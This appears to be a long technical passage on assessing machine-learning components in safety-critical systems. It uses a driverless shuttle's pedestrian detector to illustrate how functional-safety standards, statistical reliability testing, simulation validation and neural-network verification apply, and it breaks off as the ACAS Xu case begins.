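IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, assigns failure rates to four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that has to act no more than once a year, SIL 3 means a probability of failure on demand between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. The shuttle faces demands far more often, so the standard's hourly rates apply instead, and its target of 10⁻⁴ does not place it in SIL 3 even though the number matches the strict end of that band. If each shuttle makes ten crossing approaches an hour, the fleet's million approaches take 100,000 hours. One missed yield a year is then 10⁻⁵ failures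 per hour, at the lenient edge of SIL 1. An assessor should therefore state the failure figure alongside the grade.

### Why more process does not make a model more reliable

A higher grade mostly means more work during development. Putzer and Wozniak note that for ASIL D, ISO 26262 highly recommends 27 of the 34 software methods they discuss. Such methods catch mistakes in the code but not gaps in the training data. Two teams could therefore produce the same records of code reviews and coverage tests, yet one team's detector might miss children at dusk because its training data had no photographs taken at that time of day.

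Even for ordinary software, DO-178C says that engineers should not use software levels as failure rates in their safety calculations. Aviation has decades of service experience with software developed this way, which gives some reason to trust the process. Trained models have no comparable record linking the amount of development process to the rate of wrong decisions.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC examined the problem in a technical report, TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces in full as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). In ordinary safety software, engineers design a measure against each risk and can test each measure separately. In a trained model, they may add data to deal with a risk, but they cannot isolate the effect of those data, and data added later for another risk can disturb the first measure. For instance,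 if the shuttle's team added photographs of wheelchair users, it would have to test again whether the detector still found children.

The development process still matters, because careless labelling is a common cause of errors in training. But it cannot replace measuring the finished model on the demands it will face.

The older standards are also limited in scope. Putzer and Wozniak observe that IEC 61508 covers malfunctions but not how well a function performs when nothing has broken. It therefore does not cover the detector that misses a child in a dark coat.

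### How newer documents treat learned components

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448, fills this gap for cars. It covers hazards caused by an inadequate specification or insufficient system performance, and leaves faults to ISO 26262. Engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They then redesign the system to handle the known hazards and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptably low. ISO 21448 has no equivalent of an ASIL, so an assessor cannot look up how much searching is enough.

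ISO/PAS 8800 extends both car standards to AI. It addresses undesired vehicle behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors in AI elements (ISO, 2024). It focuses on machine learning in general and does not go into particular methods such as deep neural networks. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, lists what a developer's safety case must address but leaves the developer to set and justify the performance targets.

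TR 5469 comes closest to separating the role of a technique from how well engineers can assure it. Its usage levels describe the role:

- **A1:** AI in the safety-related system can make automated decisions. The shuttle's pedestrian detector belongs here.
- **A2:** AI is in the safety-related system but cannot make such decisions, as with some diagnostic functions.
- **B1 and B2:** engineers use AI only during development. In B1 the resulting function can make automated decisions, and in B2 it cannot.
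- **C:** AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often it has to act.
- **D:** engineers have separated the AI so well that it cannot affect the safety function.

The technology class describes how far existing methods can assure a component. Engineers can develop and review a Class I component under existing functional-safety standards. A Class II component needs additional methods, such as extra testing. For Class III, no known set of methods is sufficient. A neural network can span several classes, because the software library that does its arithmetic may be Class I while the trained model is Class II or III. The scheme allows Class III components only at usage level D.

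The boundary between Classes II and III is a matter of judgement. It depends on whether suitable methods exist, so new research can move a network from Class III to Class II without any change to the network. Assessors could also disagree about whether the extra methods are good enough, and TR 5469 sets no numerical threshold.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grades AI by how authority is divided between people and the machine. At Level 1 the AI assists a person, at Level 2 people and AI work as a team, and at Level 3 the AI acts with a high degree of autonomy. These levels don't measure how mature a technique is or how severe the consequences of a failure could be. A Level 1 system that gives a pilot bad advice could still contribute to a crash. EASA's 2024 guidance covers only Levels 1 and 2, so it would not cover a machine as independent as the driverless shuttle.

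Several of these documents are changing:

| Document | Status | Learning during operation |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | The 2018 edition applies. ISO closed comments on a working draft of the new Part 1 on 3 March 2026 | No specific rules for AI in the 2018 edition |
| ISO 21448 | The 2022 edition applies. ISO had a second edition at the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026 | Published scope leaves the question open |
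| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in December 2024. ISO registered proposals for a new Part 1 and Part 2 in February 2026 | Published scope leaves the question open |
| TR 5469 | Published in 2024 as advice. Its planned successor is TS 22440, and ISO/IEC closed comments on a draft of Part 3 on 11 April 2026 | Only at usage level D |
| UL 4600 | Third edition published in 2023 | Left to the developer's safety case |
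| EASA guidance | Issued in 2024. EASA published a formal proposal for comment in November 2025 | Excluded: developers must freeze the model before approval |

TS 22440 matters because it will contain requirements, whereas TR 5469 contains only advice and examples. Engineers will use the first part of TS 22440 together with existing functional-safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from DIN, the German standards body.

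Neither TR 5469 nor EASA's guidance allows a safety function to keep learning in service, because each update moves the model away from the behaviour that engineers tested. A shuttle that learned from yesterday's crossings could become better on average but worse with children, without anyone having checked it before it set off. The shuttle can still collect data for its developers to train a new version, which they would then have to assess.

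Much of the guidance is itself immature. The Safety Critical Systems Club said in 2022 that its objectives for autonomous systems were based more on theory than on practice and were not yet "proven through use".

### Placing four techniques

No standards body has graded the four techniques below. The placements are judgements, and they would change with the product and its operating domain.

| Technique and role | Readiness level | TR 5469 class | Assurance needed |
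|---|---|---|---|
| Small fixed network that tells aircraft how to avoid each other | 3 to 4 | II, close to I | DO-178C Level A or B |
| Learned detector with a rule-based planner, in the shuttle | 7 | II | ASIL C |
| End-to-end model driving the shuttle | 4 | II or III | ASIL C |
| Vision-language-action model moving a robot arm near people | 2 to 4 | III | Often SIL 2 |

The small network is the best understood of the four. Its inputs are a few numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and its weights never change. Researchers have built such networks as compact replacements for large tables of correct advice, so they can check the network's answers against the table. The network's readiness level is low because this work has taken place mostly in simulation. Its assurance level is high because bad advice could lead to a mid-air collision, though the exact level would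 depend on what other protection the aircraft has.

Learned detectors already work in production cars, for instance in automatic emergency braking, but the team still has to demonstrate the maturity of the shuttle's detector on this route, with these cameras and this planner. The detector is at level 7 if the team has integrated the parts and is testing the critical scenarios, including the van. It is Class II because engineers can measure how often it misses pedestrians and can inspect the planner's rules separately.

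The maturity of end-to-end driving depends on the role it is used in. Tesla sells cars in which an end-to-end network steers while a human driver supervises, so the technique rates high on the maturity scale for that role. Nobody supervises in the shuttle, so developers would have to demonstrate the technique's maturity again there. The model could also fall into Class III because it has no intermediate representation to inspect.

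Simulator results give some idea of progress. *SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested an end-to-end model on Bench2Drive, which has 220 short simulated routes that each contain a difficult situation, such as a pedestrian stepping out. The model completed about 67% of the routes successfully and had an overall driving score of 85 out of 100. By the end of 2025, the model in *LEAD* (2025) had scored 95. That is rapid improvement, but neither result measures how often the shuttle would fail to yield. The benchmark's designers chose hard situations, so failing a third of the routes does not mean failing a third of ordinary demands. The 220 routes are also too few to distinguish a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ from one ten times higher.

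A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs movements for a robot. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these models on simulated manipulation tasks and varied seven conditions, including lighting, camera angle and the arm's starting position. Success fell from about 95% to below 30% under modest changes to some of these conditions. Rewording the instruction had little effect, apparently because the models largely ignored it. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) found an even larger drop, from over 90% to zero, after changes to the objects, their positions, the instructions or the surroundings. Some models kept making the same grasping movements after the experimenters replaced the target object.

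These results suggest that the models had partly memorised the test tasks, so their high scores on the original tests do not justify a high readiness level. Newer models may do better, but an assessor would have to repeat the tests on the version being assessed. A model trained for one task at one fixed workbench could also reach a higher level than a model for a general household robot.

A high average success rate can also hide poor consistency. If a robot succeeds in 95% of independent attempts, it has only a 60% chance of completing ten in a row. But the same average could come from a robot that always succeeds from 19 starting positions and always fails from the twentieth. Its operator might be able to prevent failures by avoiding that position, which wouldn't work if the failures were random. A tester has to repeat the same starting conditions many times to tell these cases apart.

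### When maturity falls short of the role

The assessor should compare the evidence the role requires with the evidence engineers can obtain for the technique. If the available evidence is insufficient, the operator can narrow the role, add an independent safeguard or decide not to deploy. It makes sense to try these options in that order, because IEC 61508 also puts inherently safe design ahead of protective devices.

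Narrowing the role means reducing the harm a wrong decision can do or removing the hardest demands. The shuttle's operator could ban parking beside the crossing and have the shuttle approach more slowly. If impacts at the lower speed caused serious but survivable injuries, severity would drop from S3 to S2 and the requirement from ASIL C to ASIL B. If pedestrians also escaped more often, so that only one missed yield in 20 ended in a collision, the permitted failure probability would double to 2 × 10⁻⁴. The lower requirement applies only if the operator enforces these limits.

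If the evidence is still too weak, an independent safeguard can take over part of the safety role. For example, a separate distance sensor with a simple braking rule could stop the shuttle when anything enters its path. The learned model could then move from usage level A1 to C, provided the safeguard meets the required assurance level by itself. The assessor would also have to check that the van does not block both sensors.

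If the operator can't narrow the role enough and no safeguard can act in time, the shuttle should not drive itself. An end-to-end model can instead run in shadow mode while a human drives, so its developers can compare its choices with the driver's without putting pedestrians at risk.

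## Estimating reliability from tests and operation

Shadow mode can supply thousands of the shuttle's decisions without endangering anyone. To derive a limit on the failure probability from these recordings, the assessor defines a demand, samples demands in the proportions in which they occur in use, judges each outcome, and then infers the limit. The inference takes only a few lines of algebra and cannot reveal a mistake in the earlier steps, so those steps deserve most of the assessor's time.

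### Choosing demands and judging outcomes

For the shuttle, a demand is an approach on which it has to yield. The tester needs a source other than the shuttle to identify these approaches. A list compiled from the shuttle's own pedestrian detector would leave out everyone the detector had missed, so the shuttle would look nearly perfect. Having people review footage from a fixed camera at the crossing avoids this.

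The operational profile is how often each kind of demand occurs in actual use, for example at dusk, in rain or with a van at the kerb. The operator can estimate it by filming the crossing for long enough to include different seasons, and the tester then draws demands at random from this profile. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) calls this acceptance testing. In debug testing, engineers instead look for hard cases to find and remove faults. These cases may reveal a fault in the shuttle, but not how often pedestrians will encounter it.

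Someone must then decide whether the shuttle yielded on each demand. This is harder when a safety driver brakes first, because nobody sees what the shuttle would have done. Salako and Muhammad describe a similar difficulty with a monitor that overrides a car's planned manoeuvre, because a safe outcome after braking does not prove that the braking was necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened from data logged before the intervention, and the result depends on how they model everyone's movements. A cautious assessor would count the safety driver's braking as a shuttle failure unless the reconstruction clearly shows that the shuttle would have yielded.

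If careless reviewers overlook half of the failures to yield, a clean record that seems to support a limit of 10⁻⁴ supports only a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴.

### How long a failure-free test must be

Suppose the shuttle fails on each demand with probability *p*, independently of the other demands. The probability that it gets through *n* demands without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The assessor wants *n* to be large enough that a shuttle which misses the target would rarely manage this. For a confidence level *C*, that means

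(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 1 − *C*, so *n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*).

For 95% confidence and the shuttle's target of 10⁻⁴, *n* is 29,956 demands. When *p* is small, 3/*p* gives almost the same answer.

A test plan can also allow one failure. The assessor then chooses *n* so that a shuttle at the limit would have only a 5% chance of failing at most once:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05.

This gives about 47,400 demands. The tester has to choose the plan beforehand. If the tester plans for 29,956 demands but extends the test to 47,400 after seeing one failure, the shuttle gets two chances to pass. A shuttle with a failure probability of exactly 10⁻⁴ would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

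"95% confidence" means that a shuttle which failed more often than the target allows would have had at most a 5% chance of producing such a good record. It does not mean that the shuttle has a 95% probability of meeting its target. The test can also reject shuttles that meet the target. A shuttle with a failure probability of 10⁻⁵, ten times better than required, still has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 29,956 demands.

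The whole fleet meets 10,000 demands a year, so the failure-free test would take three years of ordinary service. Staging the demands at a closed site is quicker. Only 1% of approaches are demands, so testers who waited for pedestrians to appear would need nearly three million approaches. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains the calculation behind this shortcut, which multiplies the frequency of a triggering condition by the probability of hazardous behaviour once the condition is present. But the staged demands still have to follow the operational profile, and a dummy on a rail may not move like a child running after a parent.

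### Targets too strict to test

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) used the same formula to produce a well-known figure for self-driving cars. Given the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The rate counts deaths rather than fatal crashes, and one crash can kill several people, but people sometimes misquote the 275 million miles as a figure for fatal crashes.

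Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it lies below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries and crashes are much more common, so a few million miles without any would show that a car matched human drivers on those measures.

Software engineers had met this problem in aviation decades earlier, with targets such as one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer who knows only that a program has run for a certain time without failing. For that observer, the chance that it will run for the same time again without failing is only 50%. The observer would therefore need to see 10⁹ hours without failure to give the program a 50% chance of surviving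 another 10⁹.

Butler and Finelli (1991) came to the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* by calculating how long a test would be expected to take. If a system has a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission, engineers running ten copies at once would wait more than 114,000 years, on average, to see one failure.

Fixing bugs during the test does not solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini examined failure data from a command-and-control system whose engineers repaired faults as they appeared. By the 40th failure, the engineers had tested for 22 times the system's estimated mean time to the next failure, and by the 130th, for 70 times. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less.

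Another proposal was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. Butler and Finelli considered a case where each version fails once in a million runs and the system runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, the probability that the system fails in an hour is about 10⁻⁸. Without independence, it could be as high as about 10⁻². Establishing independence by experiment would require measuring how often two versions fail together, which is as rare as the system failure itself.

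Later writers often cited Littlewood and Strigini for a fixed limit on what testing can show, usually 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, the two replied that they had never set one, because the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget. For the shuttle, the cost of testing soon sets the limit. Its target of 10⁻⁴ takes three fleet-years to test. If the operator tolerated only one collision in 1,000 years, the target would be 10⁻⁶ and the test would take 300 fleet-years.

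### Counting earlier evidence without overcounting it

Bayesian inference can include what the assessor knew before the test, which the failure-free formula leaves out. The assessor first states how probable each possible value of the failure probability seems, which is called a prior distribution, and then updates this distribution with the test results. However, hardly anyone can justify a complete prior distribution. If the assessor picks a convenient curve, its shape adds assumptions that no evidence supports, and in a test without failures those assumptions can determine the answer.

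Conservative Bayesian inference, as used in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), requires the assessor to state only a partial prior belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁵. Infinitely many prior distributions fit that statement. The method finds the one that gives the least support to the claim after the test, and reports that level of support.

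For the shuttle, let ε = 10⁻⁵ be the engineering goal, θ = 0.9 the prior confidence in it, and *p* = 10⁻⁴ the claim. The assessor has seen *n* demands and no failures. The worst prior puts all the good 90% at ε, because among shuttles that meet the goal, one exactly at ε is the least likely to produce a clean record. It puts the other 10% just above *p*, because among shuttles that miss the target, those are the most likely to produce one. Bayes' theorem then gives the confidence in the claim:

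θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

The assessor sets this equal to 0.95 and rearranges:

[(1 − ε) / (1 − *p*)]ⁿ = (0.95 × 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 2.11,

*n* ≈ ln 2.11 / (9 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 8,300.

The shuttle therefore needs about 8,300 failure-free demands, compared with 29,956 without a prior. Fewer are needed because a 90% prior belief that the shuttle is good already gives odds of 9 to 1. Reaching 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, so the test only has to roughly double the odds.

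Most of the confidence therefore comes from the prior, and the result is very sensitive to it. If the assessor's prior confidence were 50% instead of 90%, they would need about 32,700 demands, more than the ordinary formula requires. At 95%, they would need no testing. If they had 90% confidence in a weaker goal of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the requirement would rise from 8,300 demands to about 14,900. No amount of failure-free testing would support a claim stricter than the goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about anything better than the goal.

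For cars, Zhao and colleagues found that Kalra and Paddock's requirement of 275 million miles fell to 69 million if assessors were already 90% confident that the car was a hundred times safer than human drivers. If they were only 10% confident, the requirement rose to 476 million.

To justify a prior of 90%, Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with the fraction of similar systems that, having passed similar checks, proved free of safety faults after long service. They would then lower the figure somewhat to allow for doubts about the data. They consider a strong prior most plausible for a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, such as one that stops the vehicle, because engineers can verify it by conventional methods.

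According to a formula in Littlewood and Strigini, if a development method has succeeded on all *n* previous projects and the assessor knows nothing else, the expected chance of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Reaching 90% therefore takes eight comparable systems, all of which met the 10⁻⁵ goal. Demonstrating that just one of them met it would take about 300,000 failure-free demands. A new shuttle with a learned detector is unlikely to have eight such predecessors, so its assessor should treat the figure of 8,300 as an illustration unless the shuttle also has a well-verified safeguard. The assessor also must not count the same evidence twice, for instance by using a set of trial runs to justify the prior and then including them in the 8,300.

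A single failure can eliminate this advantage. Suppose the assessor also believes that no shuttle could fail less often than once in a million demands, since brakes and sensors sometimes break. After one failure, the number of demands required rises from 8,300 to about 54,000, more than the 47,400 in the ordinary plan. The increase occurs because the worst prior changes to one in which a good shuttle fails only once in a million demands, which makes the observed failure much stronger evidence that the shuttle is bad.

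### Records that omit the type of failure

Salako and Muhammad showed in August 2026 that this reaction to a failure can be far stronger when the record gives the type of failure. They considered a self-driving car's monitor, which either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre. Some operators log which type of failure happened, while others log only that the monitor was wrong. The assessor wants 95% confidence that the combined probability of the two failures is below some limit, and begins with 90% confidence that this probability meets a much stricter goal.

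Their four theorems give the lowest justifiable confidence for two kinds of record and two kinds of prior belief. The assessor assumes a tiny minimum either for the combined failure probability alone or for the probability of each type of failure separately.

| Theorem | Does the record give the type? | What has a minimum probability? | Can confidence recover after one failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
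| 1 | No | The two types combined | Yes |
| 2 | No | Each type | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | The two types combined | Never |
| 4 | Yes | Each type | Yes, but it can take about 1,000 times as much evidence |

As long as the monitor makes no mistakes, all four theorems require the same number of correct decisions. They diverge after the first failure.

The assessor in Theorem 3 has not ruled out that a good monitor might never intervene needlessly, with all of its rare failures being missed dangers. Suppose the monitor then intervenes needlessly once. Under that assumption, the observation has zero probability if the monitor is good and positive probability if it is bad, so Bayes' theorem reduces confidence that the monitor is good to zero. No number of later successes can raise it, because each one only multiplies zero by another number.

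If the log records only "one failure", the assessor cannot make this argument. A good monitor must fail at least occasionally in one way or the other, so an unspecified failure always has some positive probability, and confidence can recover. Although the assessor has used the most pessimistic prior available, the method guarantees pessimism only for the record it receives. A fuller record could have justified much more doubt, so the claim can be too optimistic because of the missing detail.

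Salako and Muhammad offer a correction for incomplete logs. The assessor calculates the confidence for every possible division of the failures into types and keeps the lowest result, which is still zero under the belief assumed in Theorem 3.

The permanent loss of confidence shows that a vague prior can contain an extreme belief, in this case that a good monitor can never intervene needlessly, which hardly anyone would argue. The remedy is to give each type of failure its own minimum. Salako and Muhammad suggest supporting these minimums with evidence that even the best pedestrian detectors keep making both kinds of error. Their numbers, such as a goal of about one failure in ten billion decisions, are illustrations and do not come from a real vehicle. For the shuttle, this means logging needless stops and missed yields separately. Separate logs are also needed because the target covers only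 missed yields, so a combined log could not be used to test it.

### When the test mix differs from actual use

A shuttle can pass a long and carefully judged test and still miss its target if the demands came in the wrong proportions. Suppose it fails with probability 10⁻³ in low visibility and 5 × 10⁻⁵ otherwise. The overall failure probability is the average of the two, weighted by how often each condition occurs. If 5% of the test demands have low visibility, the result is

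0.05 × 10⁻³ + 0.95 × 5 × 10⁻⁵ = 9.75 × 10⁻⁵,

which is just within the target of 10⁻⁴. If 20% of the real demands have low visibility, the result is

0.20 × 10⁻³ + 0.80 × 5 × 10⁻⁵ = 2.4 × 10⁻⁴,

and the shuttle misses its target by a wide margin. The software is identical in both cases. Running more tests with the 5% mix would only make the assessor surer of the wrong number. The shuttle would in fact miss its target if low visibility made up more than about 5.3% of demands, so a gloomy autumn could be enough.

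The assessor can guard against this by keeping separate results for each condition. If the estimated share of low visibility later changes, the assessor can reweight the results without repeating the tests. However, each condition then needs enough demands of its own to give a useful limit. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) proposes measuring the mismatch by comparing how often each condition occurs in the test suite and in the intended operating domain. The comparison accounts for uncertainty in the domain's proportions, which are also estimates.

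Moving to a new place also changes the profile. Zhao and colleagues (2020) imagine a car that has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, enough for 95% confidence that it is as safe as human drivers there. If the assessor is 99% sure that the car will be no more dangerous in a second city, the car needs to drive about 19 million miles there without a death. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, because the doubt about the second city outweighs most of the evidence from the first.

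Reliability estimates for language models also depend on the mix of tasks. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) therefore weights a model's results by how often users give it each kind of task. As Zhao points out, two people who use the same model for different tasks can experience different failure rates.

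### When one demand resembles the next

All the test lengths so far assume that the outcomes of different demands are independent. But at a crossing, a low sun may dazzle the camera for half an hour, and every pedestrian in that time presents the same problem. In an extreme case, demands come in groups of ten, and the shuttle either succeeds or fails on the whole group. The 29,956 demands are then only as informative as about 2,996 independent ones. If the shuttle completes them all without failure, the test supports a limit of only 10⁻³ at 95% confidence, and confidence in the target of 10⁻⁴ falls to 26%.

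Nobody knows the true amount of dependence in advance, so Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, treat it as a second unknown, the probability that a failure follows directly after another failure. Salako and Muhammad find that when an assessor merely doubts that outcomes are independent, the lowest justifiable confidence rises at first as the failure-free record grows, but eventually falls towards zero.

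More success can reduce confidence because a very long run without failures is also consistent with a system that fails too often overall but has been in a long spell of easy conditions. If the assessor has not ruled out such spells, a run that keeps getting longer starts to look like one. The stronger the assessor's prior belief in independence, the longer it takes for confidence to start falling.

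A tester can reduce the problem by spreading demands over many days, seasons and sites. Thirty thousand demands from one sunny fortnight provide much weaker evidence than the same number from a whole year. Reporting how many separate days or groups the demands came from also helps readers judge how strong the evidence is.

### Simulation and chosen scenarios

Simulation can ease the shortage of demands, because a computer can run 30,000 crossings far faster than the fleet can meet them. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, but that the doubt had shifted to whether the test equipment and the method of judging outcomes could be trusted.

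Besides simulating ordinary traffic, developers use simulators for scenario-based testing, in which they define risky situations, such as a child stepping out from behind a van, and vary details such as speed and lighting. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, raise several objections to relying on this method.

One objection to scenario-based testing is that nobody knows when to stop. The details of a situation can combine in too many ways to test them all, and any measure of coverage depends on arbitrary choices, such as whether 20 and 22 km/h count as different speeds. Another objection is that even complete coverage gives no failure probability, because it shows which situations were tested but not how often those situations arise.

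Zhao and colleagues also argue that difficult scenarios are not always the best way to find important faults. Suppose testers sort crossing situations into 20 classes and give each class 5% of the tests. A fault that appears only in a class making up 0.1% of real demands is then tested fifty times as often as it would be under random sampling. But a fault confined to ordinary daytime crossings, which might be half of real demands, is tested only a tenth as often, even though it would injure more people. The paper cites a study of IBM software in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years, on average. Removing 100 of those would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

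Zhao and colleagues accept that scenario results can support an estimate of failure probability if testers know how often each scenario occurs. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) proposes taking those frequencies from vehicles that record continuously on the road. For each scenario, analysts multiply the frequency by the simulated probability of a crash and the severity of its consequences, then add the results over the operating domain.

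Importance sampling applies the same idea to individual tests. The tester runs difficult demands more often than they occur in operation, and weights each outcome by that type of demand's share in operation divided by its share in the tests. Suppose low visibility makes up 20% of the shuttle's real demands and the tester raises it to 50%. Each failure in low visibility counts as 0.4 of a failure, and each failure in good visibility as 1.6. With the failure probabilities used above, the weighted average is again 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, so the weights correct for the changed mix of demands. The tester can expect about five failures in 10,000 demands instead of two or three, and needs 40% fewer tests for the same precision.

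Testers can easily overdo this oversampling. If the tester raised low visibility to 80% of the test demands, the test would produce about eight failures per 10,000 demands but reduce the number of tests needed by only an eighth, because each rare failure in good visibility would count four times and make the estimate vary more. Weighting also cannot correct for a situation that the tester leaves out altogether.

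*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an independent test for self-driving cars that combines both approaches. A car first has to handle a set of predefined scenarios, like a driving test. It then drives in simulated traffic where importance sampling makes dangerous events more frequent, and testers reweight the results to obtain a crash rate. Liu and colleagues also cite a finding that over 90% of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand, which supports the objection to concentrating on exotic scenarios.

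Their method addresses the complaint that scenario tests yield no failure rate. But the rate is unbiased only for the simulated traffic, so its accuracy for real roads depends on how closely the simulator matches them. To check the match, Zhao and colleagues suggest running the same kind of scenario on the road and in the simulator, and accepting the simulator if the two estimated failure rates are likely to be within a chosen tolerance of each other.

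In an invented example, 500 road scenarios produce 17 near misses (3.4%) and 2,000 simulated ones produce 45 (2.25%). To pass, the simulator must have a near-miss rate within two percentage points of the road rate, with 95% confidence. The calculated confidence is 83%, so the simulator fails. Doubling the number of simulated runs raises the confidence to 91%, which is still too low. The developers then improve the simulator, which produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs and narrowly passes.

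Zhao and colleagues next run 50,000 scenarios in the accepted simulator and get a rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval from 2.69% to 2.98%. This narrow interval applies only to the simulator, and the rate measured on the road, 3.4%, lies outside it. They therefore say that testers need further evidence that the simulator is faithful, such as the quality of its physical models.

The check works for near misses because they are common. For missed yields, a tolerance of two percentage points would be 200 times the shuttle's target. A smaller tolerance would not help, because 500 road demands would probably produce no missed yields even if the shuttle failed ten times as often as allowed. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not yet handle rare failures. Until a method can, the shuttle's developers can use simulation to find faults and compare versions, but the assessor should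 base the claim of 10⁻⁴ mainly on physical demands, staged or real.

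## Proving properties of a learned decision function

The shuttle could still fail on an input between two tested ones, however many demands a tester runs. Analysing a neural network's weights can prove that its output satisfies a given condition for every input in a set, including untested ones. If the condition does not hold for the whole set, the analysis can end in a counterexample, a specific input for which the output breaks the condition.

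### What a proof can establish

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) call a network locally robust at a known input if it gives the same label to every input that differs from it by at most δ in each component. For a camera image, this could mean that slightly brightening or darkening any of the pixels never changes "pedestrian" to "empty road". A robust network can still give the wrong label, as a detector that reports an empty road for every image does whenever a pedestrian is present. Engineers also have to repeat the proof for each image, and they cannot list in advance every image the shuttle will take.

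An input-output rule covers a whole region of inputs that an engineer can describe, such as "if the pedestrian is less than ten metres ahead and the gap is closing, brake". Engineers can write such rules only when the inputs are quantities like distance and speed, not raw pixels. Input-output rules therefore suit networks that choose actions from the belief state better than networks that interpret images.

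Whether a vehicle stops in time depends on a sequence of decisions and on how the vehicle moves, so neither kind of proof shows that it will. Rueß and Burton express the safety of emergency braking, EB, as EB(*S*) ⊆ *S*, where *S* is a set of safe states, which means that braking from any state in *S* must leave the car in a state in *S*. Proving this requires a model of the car as well as of the network.

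### A network with two neurons

Suppose a toy network decides whether a vehicle brakes for an obstacle. Its inputs are the distance *d* and the closing speed *s*, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It has two neurons and one output, the braking score:

*h*₁ = max(0, 2*s* − *d*)

*h*₂ = max(0, *d* − *s*)

score = *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 0.1

The vehicle brakes if the score is above zero. An engineer wants to prove that it always brakes when *d* is between 0.4 and 0.6 and *s* is between 0.2 and 0.4.

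The simplest form of bound propagation passes these ranges through the network one layer at a time. The expression 2*s* − *d* lies between 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, so *h*₁ lies between 0 and 0.4. The expression *d* − *s* lies between 0 and 0.4, and so does *h*₂. The score is therefore at least 0 + 0 − 0.1 = −0.1. This bound is inconclusive because the true minimum could be on either side of zero.

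The bound is loose because the calculation treats the two neurons as unrelated. *h*₂ is zero only when *d* and *s* are both 0.4, but then *h*₁ is 0.4, so the two neurons can never both be zero.

Splitting the problem into two cases, 2*s* > *d* and 2*s* ≤ *d*, restores the missing connection. Since *d* is at least *s* in this region, *h*₂ is *d* − *s* in both cases.

- If 2*s* ≥ *d*, then *h*₁ = 2*s* − *d* and the score is *s* − 0.1. As *s* is at least 0.2, the score is at least 0.1.
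- If 2*s* < *d*, then *h*₁ = 0 and the score is *d* − *s* − 0.1. As *s* is less than *d*/2, the score is more than *d*/2 − 0.1, which is at least 0.1.

The true minimum is 0.1, at *d* = 0.4 and *s* = 0.2, so the vehicle always brakes. Branch-and-bound automates this procedure. A tool calculates a bound and, if the bound is inconclusive, splits the problem and repeats the calculation on each part. It stops when it has proved every part or found a counterexample.

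Each undecided neuron can double the number of parts, so tools try to find bounds good enough to make splitting unnecessary. Linear bound propagation does this by carrying formulas through the network instead of plain ranges. For any number *x*, max(0, *x*) is at least *x*/2. Applied to the first neuron, this gives *h*₁ ≥ *s* − *d*/2, so

score ≥ (*s* − *d*/2) + (*d* − *s*) − 0.1 = *d*/2 − 0.1 ≥ 0.1.

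This proves the property without any splitting. The factor of one half was a choice, and a factor of zero would have given the useless bound of −0.1 again. Modern tools search for good factors automatically.

### Ten properties of a collision-avoidance system

The best-known case is ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid other aircraft. Its developers originally stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory available on certified aircraft hardware. They explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together take up less than three megabytes.

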